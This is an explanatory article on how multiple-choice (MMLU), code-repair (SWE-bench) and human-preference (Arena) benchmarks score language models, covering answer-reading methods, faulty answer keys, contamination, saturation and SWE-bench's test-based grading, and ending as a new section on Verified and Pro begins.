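# Multiple-choice, code-repository and human-preference benchmarks for language models: what each measures and how an average can hide failures

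## What are the three kinds of benchmark, and what goes into a score?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks, a rule for deciding whether a system has succeeded at each task, and a way of turning the successes into a number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that a community of researchers must adopt the dataset and metric as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) widens the definition to include tests in which people interact with the system. Language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text) require this wider definition because some of their most quoted scores come from votes by visitors to a website.

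Benchmarking began as a way to compare computers before buying them. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation published reports on how different vendors' machines performed on set tasks, so that buyers did not have to compare them feature by feature. By 1976 the US government was using standard test programs when it bought computer systems. The American defence research agency DARPA made a similar method the norm in AI research in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency had funded research that made grand promises and wanted to know whether its money was producing progress. So it set narrow problems, made the training data public, and scored competitors on data they had not seen.

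Laboratories now publish scores when they release a model. Anthropic, for example, included a table of them in its 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Buyers use such tables to choose a system, though *BenchBrowser* (2026), which describes a tool for checking what benchmarks contain, rightly points out that they need to see the test items as well as the totals. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be important under the European Union's AI Act, both for showing that high-risk systems are accurate and secure and for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" and so fall under stricter duties. Scores may also affect which models the public can use. LMArena, the company behind the voting website, has told its users that their preferences already influence how developers train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest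 in saying so, but it also lets developers test unreleased models on its visitors, so the claim is plausible.

### One item from each family

Most public scores of language models come from three kinds of benchmark: multiple-choice exams, repairs to real software, and votes between two answers. An item is one question, one repair task or one vote, and the scorer is whatever decides success on an item.

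*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the usual example of an exam. Its four-option questions come from 57 subjects. One item in high-school mathematics reads: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the answer key lists B. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives A, which is one too low because the list includes both ends. A model that picks B earns the point whether it worked out the answer, remembered it or guessed.

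In the second family, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its items from "issues" on GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code in public repositories. An issue is a bug report or feature request filed by a user. In one, a user reported that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for other software, badly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must produce a patch, a file listing which lines to change. The scorer then applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

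One model's attempt at the Sphinx issue shows how strict this scorer is. Jimenez and colleagues gave the model only the project files that the human fix had changed, and the issue itself pointed to the suspect code, so the model had little searching to do. It edited the right function, but its new version behaved as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the attempt counted as a failure, just as an empty patch would have.

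The third kind of benchmark uses people's votes instead of an answer key or tests. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a visitor pasted in a biology question asking whether a plant's change between its haploid and diploid forms is an alternative life cycle, succession or an alternation of generations. One model replied with only the correct option, and the other gave the same option followed by two paragraphs of explanation. A student checking homework might prefer the short answer, while one revising for an exam might prefer the explanation.

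That prompt is a multiple-choice question, so a benchmark with an answer key would mark both models correct and score them equally. In a human-preference benchmark, a voter can still pick a winner based on taste.

Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or live, and by whether a ground truth or a human preference settles the result. MMLU and SWE-bench would both count as fixed questions with a ground truth, and Arena as live questions judged by human preference. MMLU and SWE-bench are still worth separating, because a model chooses among answers someone else wrote in an exam but has to write its own solution to a repair task, and the scorers go wrong in different ways.

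### Select, score, aggregate

However different the items look, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, break the evaluation of a language model into the same steps. Somebody selects the items, a scorer gives the model a score on each, and a rule aggregates the item scores into one number. The most familiar case is accuracy. Every item score is either 0 or 1, the selection is the whole benchmark, and the aggregation rule is the mean:

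$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here *n* is the number of items, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model succeeded on item *i* and 0 if it failed. A model that gets seven out of ten questions right has an accuracy of (1+1+1+1+1+1+1+0+0+0)/10 = 0.7, or 70%. SWE-bench uses the same formula to calculate its resolved rate, but each item is a task, and the model succeeds only if its patch passes all the required tests.

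Each step, including the selection of tasks, involves choices that are not visible in the final number. Jimenez and colleagues published a full set of 2,294 tasks and a "Lite" set of 300, which they chose to be more self-contained, and the same model can have a different resolved rate on each. On Arena, visitors choose what to ask the models, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count toward the official ranking.

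There is also more than one way to combine item results into a score. A plain mean gives every item equal weight, even a question so badly worded that strong and weak models do equally well on it. Hofmann and colleagues prefer item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, then estimates a model's ability from its pattern of right and wrong answers. Two models that each answer seven out of ten questions correctly can therefore get different ability estimates, depending on which seven they got right.

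A mean doesn't really work for Arena because each item is a contest between two models, so a model's share of wins depends on its opponents. A middling model that faced only weak opponents would look excellent. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one score and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores.

Any of these rules can also be applied to a slice, which is a subset of items that share a property, such as a subject in MMLU, a repository in SWE-bench or a language on Arena. A slice's score measures something narrower than the overall score, but it is often more useful, for example to a hospital that doesn't need a model to know about marketing.

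### The measurement contract

A benchmark's measurement contract consists of what it gives the model, what it counts as success, how it combines successes into a score, and which claim that score can support. Readers can look up the first three parts in the documentation, but the fourth requires an argument, and they tend to make mistakes there.

In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula, measurements plus assumptions imply a conclusion. The most modest conclusion is that a model would do about as well on new items of the same kind. Even this requires the test items to be independent of the model (nobody trained the model on them, for instance), drawn at random from one population, and numerous enough. Stronger conclusions need more support. Concluding that the model would do as well on other tests of the same ability requires evidence that its performance holds up when the test changes. Concluding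 that it has the ability itself requires an argument that the items represent that ability and that the scoring rule reflects success at it. Concluding that one should use the model for some purpose requires knowing that the score tracks what is useful for that purpose and that the resulting decisions are fair to the people they affect. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that one failed assumption is enough to block the conclusion.

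Existing benchmarks meet even the modest conditions only roughly. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and it is hard to describe the larger population those questions randomly sample much more precisely than "questions like these."

| Family | Input | Scorer | Unit of the score | Claim the score supports | Claim often wrongly drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | A question with four options | Answer key | Percentage of questions correct | The model picks the listed answer on about this share of questions like these | The model can do the work of the professions whose exams it passes |
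| Repository repair (SWE-bench) | An issue and the project's code | The project's tests | Resolved rate: percentage of tasks whose required tests all pass | With the same tools and prompts, the model's patches pass the tests on about this share of tasks like these | The model can do this share of a software engineer's job |
| Human preference (Arena) | A visitor's prompt, which two unnamed models answer | The visitor's vote | Arena score: points that have meaning only relative to other models | Arena's voters tend to prefer this model's answers to those of a lower-scored model | The model is more truthful or safer |

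Benchmark creators are often more careful about what scores mean than the people who quote them. Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, since a model's patch may be less thorough, efficient or readable than a programmer's. Chiang and colleagues expect their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and they state that their method assesses helpfulness but not safety. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), makes the general point that a score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the ability the test was meant to measure; nobody has established how scores convert to ability.

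Scores from different families of benchmark can't be converted into one another either. Suppose a model answers 60% of exam questions correctly, resolves 60% of repair tasks and has an Arena score of 1,500. Even the two percentages are not comparable. Blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average, whereas a random edit to a large program will almost never repair it, so the exam scale effectively starts at 25% and the repair scale near zero. One percentage point also represents a different number and kind of tasks, about 141 questions on MMLU's test set of 14,079 and about 23 repaired issues on the full SWE-bench.

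The Arena score of 1,500 is not a share of anything, and its scale has no natural zero or maximum. The predicted win probabilities depend only on the differences between models' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would leave them unchanged. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

### When the number misleads

A score can mislead even a careful reader if the benchmark's items or solutions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Developers train their models on vast amounts of text from the web, where MMLU's questions came from and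 where the human fixes for SWE-bench's issues are public. Arena's supply of new prompts gives it some protection.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. This has already happened to MNIST, once a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The attainable maximum may be below 100%, since a model with perfect knowledge would still lose points wherever the answer key is wrong.

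A scorer can misjudge an item by accepting a wrong result (a false pass) or rejecting a right one (a false fail). An error in an exam's answer key can cause both, because models that choose the wrong option gain credit and models that choose the right one lose it. In a repair task, a false pass occurs when a patch breaks something that no test checks. A false fail occurs when a patch fixes the bug but fails a test that requires a detail missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message.

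The two terms fit votes less well. If a voter prefers a fluent answer with an invented fact to a plain, correct one, the vote is a false pass as a judgment of accuracy, but it is still good data on what the voter preferred. Both answers to the biology question were correct, so neither choice would have been a mistake.

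## What does a multiple-choice score such as MMLU's measure, and how can it mislead?

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to measure how much specialised knowledge language models learn from their training text. They needed harder questions because models were already close to human performance on tests of common sense. Students collected 15,908 questions from sources including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination, university courses, and exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has at least 100 test questions.

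Written answers are hard to grade and have no standard metric, so Hendrycks and colleagues settled for multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark by comparing letters. In 2020 few models did much better than blind guessing. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25% and the largest scored 43.9%, while untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%.

Claims that a model has overtaken human experts on MMLU usually rely on the MMLU paper's figure of 89.8% for expert accuracy. That figure is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile candidate's score where exam statistics existed (about 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made what they call an educated guess for the rest.

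Much of MMLU tests recall, and a model can recall a rule without being able to apply it. GPT-3 could spell out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who introduced a harder successor to MMLU in *MMLU-Pro*, noted that most models of that time did no better on the original test when they wrote out their reasoning first. Writing it out should have helped if the questions had required much reasoning.

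### Reading the answer

One of two common ways to determine which option a model has chosen is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Their prompt contains the subject, up to five solved examples, and the new question with its options, and ends with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The evaluator looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and counts the highest as the model's answer. If B has a probability of 0.30 and C has 0.29, the model's answer is B, and it gets the same credit as a model that was certain of B.

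The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then search the text for a letter. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues' software looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if that fails, and picks an option at random if neither matches. A model that solves the problem but phrases its conclusion in an unexpected way can therefore be marked wrong, and on such questions it scores no better than a guesser would.

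These readings can give different answers for the same model and question. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in models trained to follow instructions, the most probable first letter often differed from the answer the model went on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-letter choices when the options were reordered. Since people use these models by reading what they write, it makes more sense to score the written answer.

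Small changes of format can matter as much as the reading method. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran eleven open models on MMLU under more than twenty variations, such as different symbols in place of A to D, and some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. In one experiment they shuffled the options in three subjects, after checking that no option referred to another by its letter. Yi-6b lost 8.3 percentage points, and the chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 6.0. Three subjects hold only a few hundred questions, so a change of a point or two would mean little, but these larger shifts are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4 was also sensitive to option order on MMLU's algebra, chemistry and law questions, according to *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023).

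Some models favour a position in the list of options, and some favour a particular letter wherever it stands. The solved examples in the prompt can add another pattern. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) showed this in *ABCD* with 1,000 questions whose text and options were random words. The "right" answer was arbitrary, so understanding could not raise a model's score above 25%. When they put the right answer in the same position in the examples and in the test question, some models scored above 95% by picking up the position from the examples.

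Option order and prompt format have largely stopped affecting the strongest models' scores. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Switching between three quite different prompts, one of which allowed only a single letter in reply, made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Shuffling the options changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of the six larger models' answers, but 25% to 30% of the two small models' answers. Accuracy partly limits this measure, since a model that stays 98% accurate can change few of its answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba that found a detectable position bias only in models with accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Order and format now matter mainly to people comparing small or middling models, including most people who want to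 run one on their own computer.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

One MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. Anyone who sees that the list has far more than 23 numbers can discard two options and has an even chance of guessing between the other two. Those two, 75 and 76, differ by one, which is a strong hint to check whether both ends count. A person who asks a chatbot the same question doesn't list possible answers, so the chatbot gets neither hint.

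*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between open and multiple-choice questions more formally. An open question has a set of correct answers, often a large one because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the model has to produce one of them. In a multiple-choice question, the model is given one answer from that set along with several wrong options, known as distractors, and has to tell them apart.

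They propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model under test sees the question without its options and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, that answer and the option marked correct in the answer key, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Many evaluators already use a language model as a judge, but usually without a reference answer. Matching is easier because the judge doesn't have to work out for itself whether the response is right.

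Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can check written answers and for which a multiple-choice version exists. They measured how well each grading method agreed with the program, problem by problem, using a statistic called Scott's π:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. If two graders each mark half of all answers correct and agree on 90% of all answers, π is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

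On answers from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice had a π of only 0.26. Of the errors multiple choice made, 85% were false passes, in which the model picked the right option for a problem it got wrong without options. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) reached 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher and 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference answer.

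In the same experiment, Chandak and colleagues also showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. This gave an accuracy of about 50%, very near the 52% from answer matching, but its π was 0.43. The two methods gave similar estimates of how many problems the model could solve but differed considerably on which ones.

No program can check free-text answers to MMLU-Pro or to GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that domain experts wrote GPQA and that skilled non-experts with ample resources got 34% of it right. Two people therefore graded 800 responses from four leading models, spending more than a minute on each and searching the web where necessary. Chandak and colleagues then kept only the questions that both graders thought had a single right answer and could be answered without the options,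 which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. On these questions, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scoring agreed with the human grader much less.

Rankings also changed when models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Both formats used the same questions, so the format must be responsible. On MMLU-Pro, two open models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B, fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's models rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because companies tune their commercial models for conversation, which is plausible but untested. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy dropped by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored 60%.

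Questions that begin "Which of the following" often can't be answered without their options, so they don't suit answer matching. Filtering out unsuitable questions removed more than half of them and left a higher proportion of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once, which developers would have a reason to try if important scores depended on it. For questions with one short answer, though, matching is closer than multiple choice to what a user experiences. It also cost no more to run, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

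### Right answers without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question, to test how much the options alone reveal about the answer. On items held out from training, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing scores about 10%.

We can roughly compare the two figures by assuming that the classifier can identify the answer for a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest. For MMLU, *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.39, so *k* is about 0.19. For MMLU-Pro, *k* + 0.10(1 − *k*) = 0.41, so *k* is about 0.34. Going from four options to ten reduced the score from guessing, as Wang and colleagues intended, but it seems to have let the classifier identify more of the answers. This is probably because they had GPT-4-Turbo write the extra wrong options,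 and a classifier can learn to recognise machine-written text.

The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but not that an ordinary model relies on them when it can read the question. Before its special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Models that answer correctly without seeing the question may also be reasoning sensibly from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options for 1,000 questions each from MMLU and two other benchmarks, and all twelve beat chance. They read samples of the models' written reasoning and found that some of it was shallow. One model, for example, chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or worked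 out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question for an MMLU item, its guess matched the real question 77% of the time if it chose the right option and 13% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

A student who could reconstruct an exam question from its four answers would probably know the subject fairly well. But a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training and were remembering them rather than inferring them.

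*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice benchmarks, turns this idea into a test for individual items. Three strong models are given only the options, and they choose one and guess the question. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if the models find the right option and the guessed question does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule cut the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. It flagged 12% of items in each of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These percentages are approximate because another language model judges whether the questions match, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set.

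*BenchMarker*'s finding that MMLU-Pro is no worse than MMLU is compatible with the classifier's result, because the two tests detect different things. A classifier trained on thousands of MMLU-Pro items can learn to recognize the distractors by their style, whereas *BenchMarker*'s models have had no such training. The flagged shortcuts also had little effect in normal use. Ten models were slightly less accurate on MMLU items with shortcuts (76%) than on those without (80%), and removing such items from all twelve audited benchmarks left the models' ranking unchanged.

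Stronger models may be better at picking the right answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026) tested this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the Civil Code, so a reader who knows the code can spot it without seeing the question. Ovcharov removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, could usually answer from the options. Given only the options for the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below chance, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

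A model's preference for certain answer positions can produce the same effect, so Ovcharov corrected for it by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model chooses A, B, C and D with fixed probabilities whatever the options contain, its accuracies in the four arrangements equal those probabilities, which add up to 1, so its mean accuracy is 25%. Any mean above 25% comes from what the options contain. GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above 25%, while most of the other models were within about three points of it. Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 29.2% on the uncorrected test, answered A on 92% of the items, and A is right somewhat more than a quarter of the time.

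Recognising real law is a kind of knowledge that examiners want judges to have, but a candidate who can spot a genuine statutory phrase may still not know which provision governs the case. If strong models pick correct options by recognising real law, they do know something about the subject. But that doesn't make their scores a good estimate of how they would answer the same questions from a user, who supplies no options to reason from.

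### Faults in the answer key

An MMLU score also depends on whether the answer key is correct. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. The resulting set of 5,700 annotated questions, MMLU-Redux, sorts faults into five types.

| Fault | Example or typical cause | What happens to a model that knows the subject |
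|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing | It may still guess what the examiner meant |
| Unclear options | Software split one option into two when copying the source | It may still find the intended option |
| No correct answer | The right option disappeared when someone cut five options to four | It matches the key only by luck |
| Several correct answers | One distractor is a synonym of the listed answer | It may choose the wrong right answer |
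| Wrong key | The source gives B, and MMLU lists C | It loses the point |

More than 9% of the checked questions had a fault. After adjusting for differences in subject size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 checked questions. One of the faulty questions includes sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Annotators did not agree perfectly about Virology (Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.67), so the exact count could shift by a few, but any reasonable recount would still find many faulty questions.

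These faults lower the attainable maximum. If *e* is the share of faulty items and *g* is the share of those on which a perfectly knowledgeable model happens to match the key, its score is

$$\text{maximum} = (1 - e) + e\,g$$

With *e* = 0.0649, a model that answers every sound question correctly but never matches the key on a faulty one scores 93.5%. If it matches the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, as it would by guessing, it scores 95.1%. The true maximum could be higher, since a good reader can often tell what a badly worded question was meant to ask. But a model that scores 97% on MMLU would need to match the key on more than half of the faulty questions, and extra marks at that level are weak evidence of knowledge.

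In Virology, the same formula gives 43% if no faulty items are matched by luck and 57% if a quarter of them are. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues re-examined had scored between 55% and 60% on the whole subject, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The original scores made these models look poor at virology, when the problem was mostly errors in the answer key.

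Rankings changed as well. In Virology, for example, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to joint first. But the two ranks are hard to compare, because the old one came from a longer list of models and the new one from the best ten. The new ranking also rests on only 43 sound questions, of which the top models got 40 right (93%), just three more than the last-placed model (86%). A single MMLU subject, with or without its faulty questions, is probably too small to rank models that are this close.

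Wang and colleagues had experts remove wrong answer keys and bad questions when they made MMLU-Pro, but the audit with *BenchMarker* suggests that the machine-written distractors introduced new errors. It flagged distractors that were actually correct in 22% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The listed answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change". A model that picks the distractor is marked wrong, so some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty comes from faulty questions.

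### Contamination

Faulty questions can also help to expose memorisation, because a model that has never seen a wrong answer key should rarely reproduce it. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, Gema and colleagues found models that matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They take this as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions in training. The Professional Law result could have another cause, though. One fault they describe in that subject is that questions do not make clear which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will match the key without having memorised anything.

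Many MMLU questions can be found online. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues searched the web for a sample of them and found 45%, counting only pages that contained the question itself, not just the relevant fact. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found only 13.8% of 513 questions. However, they checked only short extracts from five results of one search service, Tavily, which agreed less well with human searchers than Google did in *BenchMarker*'s comparison. The higher figure is therefore probably more accurate. Reddy and Karmakar's rates for single subjects, such as 66.7% for Philosophy, are based on nine questions each, which is too few to be reliable.

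Some MMLU questions are in the collections of web text that developers draw on for training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found questions from both MMLU and MMLU-Pro in large web crawls. *Gaperon* (2025) traced much of MMLU's Electrical Engineering subject to one educational website, which also gives answers and explanations.

How much this inflates scores is harder to measure. In the *BenchMarker* audit, ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items that the search had found and 75% on the others. The found items may also be easier, because teachers and flashcard sites tend to copy standard questions. Across all twelve benchmarks in the audit, the gap was about two points, and dropping the contaminated items did not change the models' ranking.

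Rewording the questions tests more directly whether models have memorised them. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to people and events indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Memorised wording would explain the fall, but so would vaguer or harder questions, and 100 questions are too few to separate these explanations. The same ambiguity affects *MMLU-CF* (2024), a replacement benchmark of reworded questions from a new collection, on which GPT-4o scored 73.4%, against 88.0% on MMLU.

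Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models on MMLU-Pro with the options in their published order and with every right answer moved to the same position. Many of the models did best with the published order, as one would expect if they had seen the questions before. But putting every right answer in the same position is unusual, and it could lower a model's score for other reasons.

These results make it very likely that today's models were trained on much of MMLU, and fairly likely that this has raised their scores by an unknown amount. There is less reason to think this exposure explains why one leading model outscores another, since their developers have all had access to the same web.

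### Saturation

MMLU no longer separates the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later its leading competitors were still at 86% to 87%. Wang and colleagues responded with MMLU-Pro. They discarded 5,886 questions that most of eight small models answered correctly, added harder problems from other sources, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, at 72.6% and 63.7%. Writing out its reasoning also raised GPT-4o's score on the new test by 19 points, which suggests that the test depends less on recall than MMLU does.

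By August 2026 several models had passed 90% on the original MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The highest attainable score is perhaps 94% or 95%, so these models have only a few points left to gain, and some of those depend on guessing what a faulty question was meant to ask.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure saturation. They take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ and compare the gap with its expected random error:

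$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly apart. Akhtar and colleagues set *n*eff, which represents the size of the test, to the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because they are large.

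That choice matters a great deal for a test like MMLU. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on its 14,042 released test questions. The square root of that number is about 118, which makes *R* about 0.54 and *S* about 0.75, or "high" saturation on Akhtar and colleagues' scale. With the full number of questions, *R* would be 5.9 and *S* practically zero. By ordinary standards, a two-point gap on 14,000 questions is statistically significant. Any argument that the test is saturated therefore has to rest on other sources of error, such as faulty answer keys, prompt format and contamination, which can easily shift a score by two points and do not shrink as a test gets longer. When Akhtar and colleagues reran their analysis with the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

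By their preferred measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 had done so, too few to be conclusive. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the difference is not statistically significant.

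OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 without MMLU scores, and recent reports on leading models favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond. MMLU results now appear mostly for models from smaller or newer developers, including the Indian models in the August comparison, which do best on the tests that the leading developers have dropped. A missing score does not prove that a model would have scored near the maximum, because the developer may have left the test out for other reasons, such as the cost of running it or a wish to show the model in its best light.

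## How does SWE-bench grade a code change, and what does a pass show?

SWE-bench accepts a model's patch if it passes the project's tests, even if it looks nothing like the patch a programmer wrote. But the project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not to grade other patches.

### One task from start to finish

Every task starts as a pull request, which is a change that somebody proposes to a project on GitHub. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it if they accept it. One pull request fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user had reported that its HuberRegressor tool crashed on true-or-false data, although a similar tool converted such data to numbers. The pull request also added a test.

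Jimenez and colleagues turned this into a task by splitting the pull request in two. The changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the gold patch, the human fix that serves as a reference solution. The model receives the repository as it stood just before the fix, the issue text, and any comments posted before work on the fix began, but not the hidden tests or the gold patch.

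Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrote a patch that added a small function to convert true-or-false values to numbers. The grading software installed the old code, added the hidden tests, applied the patch and ran the tests.

SWE-bench grades a patch with two groups of tests, which Jimenez and colleagues identify by running the tests with and without the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail without the gold patch and pass with it, so they check whether the model has fixed the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check whether the model has broken something that used to work. The scikit-learn task has one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests, and Claude 2's patch passed all ten.

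Claude 2 did worse on a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user wanted the library to accept commands in lower case as well as capitals when reading a certain kind of data file. Claude 2 found the pattern that matched the commands and changed its capitals to lower case, so the library no longer recognised commands in capitals. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the pass-to-pass tests.

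A patch has to pass every test in both groups. If *F*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests of task *i*, and *p*(*t*) is 1 when test *t* passes and 0 when it fails, the score for the task is the product

$$s_i = \prod_{t \in F_i \cup P_i} p(t)$$

A patch scores 0 if it fails any test or cannot be applied to the code. The resolved rate is the mean score over all tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that each human fix had changed, it resolved 110 of the 2,294 tasks, or 4.8%.

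They also sorted 1,078 of its patches, all of which applied to the code, by the tests they passed:

| Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Number of patches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 110 | 1 |
| All | Not all | 26 | 0 |
| Some | All | 15 | 0 |
| Some | Not all | 20 | 0 |
| None | All | 471 | 0 |
| None | Not all | 436 | 0 |

Only 61 of Claude 2's failed patches passed any fail-to-pass test, so partial credit would not have raised its score much. But the all-or-nothing rule gives the same zero to the 471 patches that had no effect the tests could detect and the 436 that fixed nothing and broke something. Anyone planning to let a model edit working software would want to know which kind of failure is more common.

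The pass-to-pass tests come only from the test files that the pull request changed. The median task has 51 of them, in codebases that average 438,000 lines. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite research in which some models' patches broke tests elsewhere in the project that SWE-bench does not run.

### Verified and Pro

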